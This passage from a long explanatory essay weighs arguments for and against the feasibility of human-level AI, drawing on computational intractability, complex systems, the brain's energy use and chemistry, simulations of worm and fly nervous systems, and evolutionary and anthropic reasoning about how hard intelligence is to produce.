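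A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more cautiously, describing learning as intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". As Chollet argued, every learner needs built-in assumptions. For example, a network designed for photographs treats nearby pixels as related.

The right assumption can make learning much easier. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches, and it is on whenever an odd number of certain secret switches are on. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on, and must work out which switches matter. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that methods based on gradients can't solve this kind of problem in a reasonable time. A guess that includes every secret switch but one is right only half the time, so the learner can't tell that it is close. But a method that assumes the lamp follows this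 kind of rule can turn each example into an equation and usually find the answer from little more than 100 examples. Photographs are much easier for gradient descent, partly because a network that has learned to recognise only ears and fur already does better than chance at finding dogs.

Human writing also seems to be learnable to some extent. Language models usually continue a sentence sensibly, even after hundreds of pages of text, while a program that picked words at random almost never would. It is hard to believe that language models fail a test that only requires doing slightly better than chance. This doesn't show that all human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, and the question remains open.

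The theorem is also about imitation, since Dr Ingenia's program has to do what people do, including making their mistakes. A chess program that always found the best move would imitate a person poorly, even though it would play very well. So even a correct proof would not show that machines can't perform as well as people, especially if the machines learn from rewards instead of human examples.

A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), finds that many other arguments against language models are also unproven claims about what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument instead concerns the difficulty of thinking itself. After any change, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs still hold. If someone moves a cup, for example, its colour stays the same, but the book underneath it may now be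 free to pick up. Solving this problem perfectly is intractable in general. But nobody has shown that people solve it perfectly, and they often overlook consequences, so a machine might not need a perfect solution either.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible and that no computer will have human-like intelligence. They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer.

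In their sense, a complex system is one in which the parts and their interactions change over time, small differences can grow, and behaviour depends on context. This differs from a clock or the planets going round the sun, whose parts keep following the same few equations. Past data may therefore be a poor guide to a complex system's future. Conversation is one of their main examples, because a single remark can change what two people are talking about, and even what they take earlier remarks to have meant.

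The argument needs a further premise, that a machine can match a system's abilities only by modelling the system. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess has fixed rules, unlike most of life. But shepherds bred dogs that could manage unpredictable sheep on open hillsides without having a mathematical model of a dog's brain. They bred from the dogs that worked well.

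Landgrebe and Smith might answer that a dog is a complex system, whereas a computer program is a piece of mathematics. A trained language model is a mathematical formula, and one could call it a rough model of how people write. A rough model can still give good answers because, as with the simulated doctor, a good answer need not be the one that a particular person would have given. Two good translators can produce different versions of the same letter without either having modelled the other. Landgrebe and Smith also argued, in a book published a few months before ChatGPT was released, that machines would not master human language. Language models may still fall short of mastery, but GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game shows that a machine can hold a convincing short conversation without anyone having modelled a speaker's brain.

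They therefore draw a conclusion about performance from a premise about mechanism. Even if nobody can model a brain, that rules out only one route to AGI.

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) makes the narrower claim that today's kinds of neural network can't produce AGI at any size because they can't reorganise their own structure. This is a conceptual argument, not a proof, and even if it is correct, it doesn't apply to programs that can reorganise themselves.

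### Whether the proofs would rule out brains and evolution

Human brains exist, and evolution produced them. If an argument against intelligent machines would also rule out either of these facts, it must contain a mistake.

Penrose's argument passes this test because he rejects the second premise of the simulation argument. Brains could have evolved to use the quantum processes he proposes without anyone understanding those processes. But his argument's only support for this unusual physics is the claim that mathematicians can see the truth of G.

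Part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument would also rule out human intelligence, because if no system could learn from past experience how to cope with a changing world, people couldn't either. Their claim that nobody can model a brain doesn't have this problem, since evolution produced brains without modelling anything. A computer might also produce intelligence through an evolutionary process, without a model of the brain, though Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that evolution in a computer lacks some of the freedom of evolution in nature.

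A child is the obvious test case for van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because she learns to behave like the people around her from a few years of examples. They could reply that she starts with a brain that already contains the right assumptions, but this leaves open how evolution found those assumptions. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes can't feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either the standard assumption behind intractability proofs is false, or an almost impossibly unlikely event happened on Earth. In the second case, only the rare planets where it happened would have anyone who could ask about it.

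Another possibility is that evolution solved an easier case of the problem, as the host did with the guest list. Evolution also didn't have to imitate an existing species. Dr Ingenia has to match the way people already behave, whereas any sufficiently intelligent descendants of early apes would have been a success. The existence of people therefore doesn't refute the theorem about imitation, though it does show that a physical process can produce general intelligence without anyone designing it. That process had a whole planet and billions of years, and engineers may not be able to run a similar search.

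## Evidence from neuroscience: energy, chemistry and simulated brains

A program that behaves like a person could be mathematically possible and still need more electricity than anyone can supply. Whether it would need that much depends on how neurons and chips work. Neuroscientists have also begun to simulate small nervous systems on computers, so there is now some evidence from real attempts as well as thought experiments.

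### How much energy thinking takes

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard used energy to argue against substrate independence. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, treats his argument as a forerunner of her own. In outline, Thagard's argument is:

1. In the real world, information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material a system is made of.
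3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Every real brain or computer needs energy, but a Turing machine doesn't, because it is a mathematical model. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Thagard accepts the theory that our ancestors could only sustain such large brains once they had learned to cook, because cooked food is easier to digest. He supports the second premise by pointing out that neurons run on glucose and chips run on electricity, and that the same work can take very different amounts of energy in each.

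Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one premise to the next. For example, an evening lecture depends on electric light, and the price of the electricity depends on whether the local power station burns coal or gas, but the lecture doesn't depend on coal. He claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and he does not think that AI is impossible.

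The argument gives good reason to think a system's material affects how fast it can think and how much energy it uses. Showing that silicon is unsuitable would also require figures for the size of the difference. Thagard puts the brain's power at about 20 watts. He cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, which is about the output of a nuclear power station and about 25 million times the brain's power.

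Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, need much less power. They have many simple processors working at once, and each sends a signal only when it has something to pass on. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from the mid-2010s, had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 chips and about 6 kilowatts. This figure is very rough, because it ignores the energy needed to send signals between chips, and TrueNorth's neurons were far simpler than real ones and had far fewer connections. But the estimates of half a gigawatt and 6 kilowatts are both for silicon, so the design of the hardware can matter as much as the material.

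Chirimuuta quotes a more recent comparison by Jamadar and colleagues, in which the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large high-performance computing cluster runs on about 2 megawatts. They describe this as a difference of up to six orders of magnitude (powers of ten), but 2 megawatts is about 120,000 times 17 watts, which is closer to five.

The comparison is between one person's brain and a whole building of computers, which is not simulating a brain and may be doing many people's work. If 100,000 people used the cluster at once, each person's share would be 20 watts. A brain also needs a body, and if it uses a fifth of the body's energy at rest, the whole person needs about 85 watts. The brain does better on the energy used for learning. In its first 20 years, a brain running at 17 watts uses about 3 megawatt-hours, which the cluster would use in an hour and a half.

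### Medium independence

Philosophers of computing usually say "medium" where others say "substrate". John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems, which consist of symbols and rules. Chess is a formal system, and two people can play the same game with wooden pieces, with bottle tops or by post.

Gualtiero Piccinini uses the term "medium independence" to describe physical processes, and contrasts it with multiple realizability. Mousetraps are multiply realizable but not medium independent, because every mousetrap has to act on mice. Morse code is medium independent because it needs only a difference between long and short signals, which can be flashes, sounds or pencil marks. Piccinini thinks all computation, including the brain's, is medium independent in the same way.

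In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams argues that the term has two meanings, because a description can be abstract in two ways. It can describe a mathematical object, as the rules of chess do, or describe a physical object but leave out some details, as a street map does.

Chirimuuta thinks that people who call the brain medium independent often mistake a useful model of the brain for evidence that the brain is carrying out a formal system. Neuroscientists' models leave out details, as maps do, and a useful map of a city is not evidence that the city is carrying out a formal system. Engineers built digital computers to run formal systems, but brains did not evolve for that purpose. Chirimuuta adds that even if the brain did run a formal system, this would be of little practical interest if running it in another material took "a data centre the size of Asia".

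She therefore asks what is feasible. By her definition, what a system does is practically medium independent if two conditions hold:

- There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
- The description is rich enough to account for everything researchers have found that the system can do.

Living cells and inorganic chips count as fundamentally different materials. A process is feasible if the laws of nature allow it and people could reasonably be expected to have the resources for it without speculative technology. Anything that fails either condition is practically medium dependent. For example, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers large and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. But Chirimuuta counts what digital computers do as practically medium independent, because engineers could probably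 make somewhat less efficient ones from other chemical components. She expects quantum computers to be practically medium dependent, because ordinary computers could not match their speed.

Today's artificial neural networks run well on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and can do only some of what the brain does. A model of every molecule in the brain might reproduce everything the brain does, but no computer could run it. It is uncertain whether a model with a level of detail between these two could both run on a computer and reproduce everything the brain does. Chirimuuta thinks that evolution makes this very unlikely.

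### Why evolution would exploit its material

One of her examples is a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, it conveys one bit of information. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, it conveys three bits, since 2³ = 8, but a gust of wind is more likely to cause a mistake with this second code. Digital computers use the first. A transistor's voltage can take many values, but the computer treats one range as 0 and another as 1. It also uses energy to run fans, so that heat doesn't push a voltage into the wrong range.

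*The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024) describes a thought experiment about sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. A farmer could build paths with electric fences to make the sheep stand where the code requires. This would be expensive, but it would work equally well with goats. The farmer could instead let the sheep wander, and observers could learn over time what their movements reveal about the weather or the grass. This is cheaper and conveys more, but it would stop working if the sheep were replaced with goats, because goats wander differently.

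Her argument about the brain is roughly this:

1. Nervous systems evolved under strict limits on energy.
2. A system can process more information with the same resources if it makes use of more of its material's properties.
3. The more of those properties it uses, the harder it is to get the same functions from a different material.
4. So the brain is very probably practically medium dependent.

Neurons do seem to save energy in this way. Most signalling in the brain uses chemical reactions that need little energy and work over short distances. Spikes, the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres, use more energy, and neurons use them where a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. Molecules that cells already used for other purposes also evolved new signalling roles. Chirimuuta claims only that the brain is much less wasteful than a medium-independent system would be,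 not that it is as efficient as possible.

She concludes that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible", and that the only feasible route may be to engineer living tissue. By "human-like AGI" she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. This definition is narrower than the human-task standard, so a machine that did every human job by other methods would not prove her wrong. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have "an alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence.

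The first two steps are plausible, but the third does not extend to everything a system can do. A pendulum clock depends on gravity and the length of its rod, while a quartz watch uses neither and keeps better time. A pendulum is therefore necessary to reproduce the clock's mechanism, but not to tell the time.

The argument also doesn't establish how much energy evolution saved by using the properties of living cells. A digital copy would be possible, though energy-intensive, if those properties made brains ten times more efficient, but impossible in practice if they made brains a trillion times more efficient. Chirimuuta acknowledges that researchers still need to estimate what it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit.

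Her second condition is also very strict. She restricts it to what the brain does for cognition, but later argues that no clear line separates the brain's cognitive properties from the rest. Without one, almost any chemical detail might count, and the brain would be practically medium dependent nearly by definition. A much simpler description might be enough for a copy that only had to reason and learn as well as a person. Chirimuuta herself cites a study by Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

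### What the brain's chemistry does

The case for including chemical detail comes largely from Rosa Cao, whose example of nitric oxide spreading through cell membranes is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace neurons with silicon. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that Putnam was too confident that very different materials could play the same mental roles. Many materials can hold a door open, but the more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials can do all of them, and parts of the brain do many at once.

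The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between cells in the brain. When cells use ATP, one of the products is adenosine, which acts on neurons and makes people sleepy. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors. A silicon neuron that ran on electricity would not produce adenosine as a by-product, so engineers would have to add a separate system to track how hard each part of the brain had been working.

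Cells other than neurons also matter. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly affect how the flies respond when startled. The neuron may not be the right unit to copy either, because a single branch of a neuron can produce local spikes and release neurotransmitter without affecting the rest of the cell.

Simulating all this molecule by molecule is far beyond any computer. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, describes the inside of a cell as a storm, in which water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

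However, scientists can often predict what a large number of molecules will do without following each one. Weather forecasters use the temperature and pressure of the air, not the paths of its molecules. If a chemical's only effect were to make a neuron fire 10 per cent more often, a simulation could represent the chemical with one number. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of bacteria, which switch genes on and off through chains of chemical reactions. Biologists can describe these chains simply, with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

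Nobody knows how much of the human brain's chemistry biologists could summarise in this way. Cao's doubts are about reproducing all the mental states of a normal brain in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter in those cases.

### Whether the brain's computations need its chemistry

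In *Neurocognitive Mechanisms Some Clarifications*, Piccinini (2022) accepts that chemistry matters to the brain but does not think this refutes medium independence. He holds that computation must be medium independent and that the brain's cognitive processes are largely computational, even though some medium-dependent phenomena affect them. He and Neal Anderson argue that the rate and timing of spikes carry much of the information in the brain, and that other materials could produce pulses with the same rate and timing.

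In reply to Chirimuuta, they distinguish a computation from how a particular system carries it out. Someone doing long division on paper depends on the paper staying dry, and a calculator depends on its battery, but both can do the same division. Evolution found an efficient way to run a computation in living cells, but this does not show that the computation can't run elsewhere. Chirimuuta reports a similar point from Zoe Drayson, who thinks that the physical properties of neurons obviously affect how the brain processes information, but that computing means implementing a formal system, which does not depend on any particular physical property.

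Piccinini and Drayson's reply works against the claim that the brain's computations are medium dependent in principle, but it leaves two other possibilities open. A computation might be possible in silicon but require far too many resources, which is Chirimuuta's current position. Or some of what the brain does might not be computation in Piccinini and Drayson's sense.

*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, examines the second possibility by comparing the brain with the gut. Digestion depends on its medium because it consists of particular chemical changes to particular substances. Nobody has shown that the brain's code consists only of spikes, and the abstract proposes that some neurotransmitters are part of it. If so, some cognitive operations may not be computations, the brain may not carry out the kinds of computation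 that mathematicians have defined, or some computations may depend on their medium.

These are partly different ways of using the word "computation". An engineer would still need to know whether a number representing the amount of dopamine at a synapse can do the dopamine's job. It might in a simulation where every part reads the number, because simulated neurons don't need real molecules to bind to, but it would not in a device that had to connect with living neurons.

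### Whether a more expensive intelligence is a different kind

ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 150 kilowatts. A pocket calculator can do the same sums on the power from a small solar cell, and they are the same kind of sum despite the difference in energy. Likewise, a computer that could reason and learn exactly as a person does would have the same intelligence in performance and learning, even if it used a million times as much energy.

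The resources a system needs can still affect what it can do, mainly by making it slow. An animal that takes a minute to recognise a predator can be eaten before it reaches the right conclusion. For this reason, Thagard argues that a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. A simulated brain that took a year to understand one sentence could not hold a conversation, and it would fail most performance tests with realistic time limits.

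High energy use is also weak evidence of a different mechanism. ENIAC and a modern computer both add digits by fixed electronic rules, though ENIAC used far more power. Two systems could also use the same amount of energy and work in completely different ways. The energy requirement matters more for predicting whether anyone will build such a machine, and it can change. The estimate of half a gigawatt applied to the computers of 2020 and to one way of building a network.

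### Simulating a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its neural connections, or connectome, traced through thousands of electron-microscope images. Computers of the 1980s could already handle 302 simple units, so if the connections were all that mattered, a simulated worm should have followed fairly soon.

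It did not, partly because the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each affects the next. Many of the worm's neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they have no synapse with. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and measured how the rest of the brain responded, obtaining results for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that chemical signals outside the synapses were part of the reason. This directly supports Cao and Chirimuuta, in one of the simplest nervous systems.

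In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulation that joined a model of the worm's nervous system to a model of its body in a virtual fluid. They included 136 of the 302 neurons, mainly those involved in sensing and movement, and modelled the electrical behaviour of each in some detail. They did not know the true strengths of the connections, so they adjusted the simulated strengths until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together about as much as in recordings from real worms. They also had to fit the link between the motor neurons and the muscles.

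The simulated worm moved towards a source of food in a zigzag, as real worms do. This shows that a partial copy of the nervous system, with fitted connections, can produce one realistic behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the copy works as the worm does, because many sets of connection strengths might produce the same correlations and the same zigzag. The model also did not learn, whereas a real worm can learn to avoid a smell it associates with harmful bacteria.

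### Simulating a fruit fly

In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model of nearly the whole brain. They took the connections from the map and used estimates of each neuron's main neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

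They represented each neuron by a single voltage, *v*, which changes according to a simple rule:

*τ* · d*v*/d*t* = −(*v* − *v*₀) + *I*

Here *I* is the input from other neurons, *v*₀ is the resting voltage, and *τ* determines how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, affects its neighbours, and starts again from rest. Several inputs in quick succession will make a neuron fire, but the same inputs spread over a longer time leak away before *v* reaches the threshold.

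The model leaves out the shapes of the neurons, most of the slower chemical signals, the direct electrical connections between cells, and learning. Every neuron follows the same rule with the same settings, and none fires unless something stimulates it. Such a model should be useless if every detail of the fly's chemistry were essential.

Shiu and colleagues tested it on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. The model predicted which neurons in between would matter. The researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate particular neurons in living flies and watching whether the proboscis came out. Most of the predictions were right. The model also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

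This is a better test than the worm's zigzag because the researchers did not tune the model's connections to produce the behaviour, and they checked its predictions by intervening in real animals. It shows that the wiring and the type of each connection determine most of what happens in some quick reflexes. However, one would expect the slower chemistry to matter least in reflexes. The model does not include hunger, which changes over hours, depends on hormones and determines whether a real fly responds to sugar.

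The Shiu model has no body. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical simulation of a fly's body that could walk and fly. They controlled it with an artificial neural network that was not based on a fly's connectome, and used rewards to train the network to move the legs and wings as real flies do in recordings. The resulting behaviour looked like a fly's, so realistic walking and flying didn't require the fly's own mechanism.

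These projects also give some idea of how much computing power a simulated brain needs. An ordinary laptop can run the Shiu model of the fly brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and each neuron has many more connections, but the lack of a human brain map to copy is a more serious obstacle for now. Nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry a copy would have to include, either. The fly model works without much of it, but the worm recordings show that leaving it out causes errors.

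### Networks that predict brain activity

Other researchers compare brains with artificial neural networks that were not designed to copy them. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained such networks to recognise objects in pictures. They then showed the same pictures to monkeys and recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, although none had been trained on brain recordings.

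Researchers usually predict a neuron's activity with a weighted sum of the activities of many units in the network. If two units have activities *x*₁ and *x*₂, for example, the rule might be that the neuron fires 0.5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ times. For a picture that gives *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 3, the rule predicts that the neuron will fire 8 times. The researchers choose the weights that best match the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test them on the others.

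Similar methods work for language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that, in some data sets, the internal activity of some language models predicted people's brain responses to sentences about as well as possible given the noise in the recordings. Cao mentions both lines of research as examples of systems unlike brains reproducing narrow abilities fairly well. Piccinini and Anderson go further and treat the success of such networks as a sign that neural computation is medium independent.

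A good prediction can have other explanations. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined some of the language results. The earlier tests had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into one set for fitting and another for testing, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as one used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, and neighbouring sentences tend to have similar recordings. With this split, a model given only information about which sentences were close together predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

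Even when the test is sound, the network and the neuron may respond to different things that tend to occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to faces and a unit in the network responds to skin texture. Most faces in ordinary photographs come with visible skin, so the unit's activity will predict the neuron's well. But a line drawing of a face has no skin texture, so the neuron would respond to it and the unit would not. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a difference of this kind between networks and people. When shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people called it a cat, while the networks tended to call it an elephant.

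Fitting the weights can also select whatever is useful in thousands of units and discard the rest. A network could therefore contain everything needed to predict a neuron's activity, along with much that has no counterpart in the brain. Two systems that solve the same problem will often need some of the same information, such as where the edges in a picture are, even if they calculate it differently.

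Interventions give stronger evidence. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used an artificial neural network to design unnatural pictures that would make particular neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire as strongly as possible. Many of the pictures drove the neurons harder than any natural image the team tried. The network had therefore captured something about what those neurons respond to, beyond the correlations in ordinary photographs. But it might not calculate the response through the same steps as the brain. To test that, researchers would have to disable matching parts of the network and the brain and see whether both then make the same mistakes.

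## The evolutionary record and how hard intelligence is to produce

Natural selection produced people without a plan or any understanding of brains, so perhaps human engineers, who can plan, can produce something as intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec has made this argument since 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes him as saying that nature's examples of intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared these examples to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

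Moravec (1980) also used the evolutionary record to decide what to build. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* points out that almost all natural systems with the abilities AI researchers want are large animals that move around. Plants, and animals that stay in one place, have no complex nervous systems or eyes that form images. Moravec concluded that roving robots were on the direct path to human-level machines. An earlier paper, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), objects that AI researchers' ideas at the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

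Chalmers gives the argument in a short form:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So we can probably produce it before long.

Unlike Chalmers's argument about emulation, this one doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Its first premise is well supported, but the second combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

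### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
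5. So they will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premises 1 and 4 and examine the other two. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman argues for premise 3 by treating what evolution can do as an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Evolution tries random changes in large populations over many generations, while people have theories and foresight. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which would be much harder for evolution to produce.

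The limit is not completely reliable, because living cells appeared early in Earth's history but chemists still can't make one from simple ingredients. Shulman and Bostrom accept that premise 3 needs support from outside the argument, such as a good record of progress in AI research. They add that someone optimistic enough about AI researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but doesn't rely on engineers being clever. According to this argument, we will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce human intelligence, and an evolutionary algorithm could then produce comparable results. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that this would take far more computing power than existed in 2012, unless engineers could find much more efficient ways to search.

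Both versions depend on premise 2. If intelligence arises on only one planet in a billion, an evolutionary algorithm might have to simulate a billion planets to find it, and engineers would have less reason to expect the problem to be manageable.

### Why our existence proves less than it seems to

Evolution did produce human intelligence, but people would observe this even if it had been extraordinarily unlikely, so premise 2 is less obvious than it seems. If intelligence arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it arose. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

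Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet where it had never evolved.

Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence arises on 1 in 10 planets with life, and on the hard hypothesis, it arises on 1 in a million. If the universe has a trillion planets with life, it contains 100 billion civilisations under the easy hypothesis and a million under the hard one.

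| Way of reasoning | What it compares | Easy hypothesis | Hard hypothesis | Resulting probability of "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | Chance that a random planet with life has intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% |
| Self-sampling assumption | Share of evolved intelligent beings who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Self-indication assumption | Number of civilisations | 100 billion | 1 million | 99.999% |

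We didn't pick Earth at random from all planets with life, because we could only do this calculation on a planet where intelligent life had already evolved. Naive updating ignores this and treats Earth as a random draw. A randomly drawn planet with life would be 100,000 times as likely to have intelligent life on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one, so finding intelligent life there would move the odds from even to 100,000 to 1 in favor of the easy hypothesis.

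According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. If that class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so the observation leaves the odds even. This holds only if the universe is large enough to contain intelligent life under both hypotheses. If only one planet had ever had life, the existence of intelligent beings there would favour the easy hypothesis by 100,000 to 1.

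The self-indication assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses that imply more observers like you. If civilisations are about equally large, the easy hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many observers, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely. This matches the naive result without assuming that Earth was a random draw.

### Choosing between the two assumptions

Shulman defends the self-indication assumption with a story about a radio show. The host tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone book if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because you were 100 times as likely to get a call if the coin landed tails. But everyone in the phone book exists whichever way the coin lands. Someone who rejects the assumption can reply that existing is not like receiving a call, since nobody was waiting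 to be chosen to exist.

The self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. Suppose ordinary evidence favored, by a trillion trillion to one, the hypothesis that intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over the hypothesis that it arises on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. The assumption also implies that if you think there is even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that it does.

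Two facts limit how strongly self-indication favours very easy evolution. We live on a fairly old planet, and we see no aliens. If intelligence nearly always arose quickly, there would be fewer late civilisations like ours, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans evolved. But extreme difficulty remains very unlikely for anyone who accepts the assumption.

Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't show how hard intelligence is to produce, but other facts about evolution can still help answer that question.

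### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened again in another branch of life. When similar traits evolve separately, which biologists call convergent evolution, it is evidence that the trait was not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, use tools and communicate by visual signals. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows also deceive other birds to protect their hidden food. Elephants, whose ancestors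 separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

These animals make it much less likely that memory, flexible learning or tool use required extreme luck after the first nervous systems evolved. But an octopus's intelligence might be impossible to extend to a human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which can't easily be adapted to do anything else.

The common ancestor may also have been lucky. Eyes evolved in many separate lines, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which those lines inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and crows may have had an unusual kind of nerve cell that later made intelligence possible. All its descendants would then have benefited from the same piece of luck, so the intelligence of octopuses and crows would not be evidence that such luck is common.

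No other living animal has human-level intelligence. This could be because there is a very hard step between crows and people, but it might also be because people were first. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. It adds that anthropologists have struggled to find a single uniquely human trait that explains our technology. Other animals also use tools, show creativity and pass on learned behaviour. These abilities may still have to reach a certain strength together before a species can build a civilisation, and we cannot judge how hard that is from any other surviving animal.

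### Bird and mammal brains

Crows would be weaker evidence if they had inherited the important parts of their brains from an ancestor they shared with us. Mammals have a neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain. Birds have clumps of neurons without neat layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists a century ago took this as a sign that much of birds' behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten began comparing the brain circuits of mammals and birds. Researchers have since found that both have similar chains of three kinds of neuron. One receives signals from the senses, one combines them, and one sends the result to other parts of the brain. Some researchers argued that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago.

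Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tested this idea in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) by tracking how the circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They labelled newly formed cells with a chemical to find out when each group of neurons appears in a chick embryo, and compared which genes are active in individual cells. If birds and mammals had inherited the same circuit, its parts should form in matching regions and in a similar order.

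Two chick brain circuits that researchers had compared with the neocortex develop differently from the neocortex in mice. In one of them, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, while in mice other neurons form before them. That circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic brain than the neocortex does. The excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, mostly develop into different types in chicks and mice. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and came to work in similar ways.

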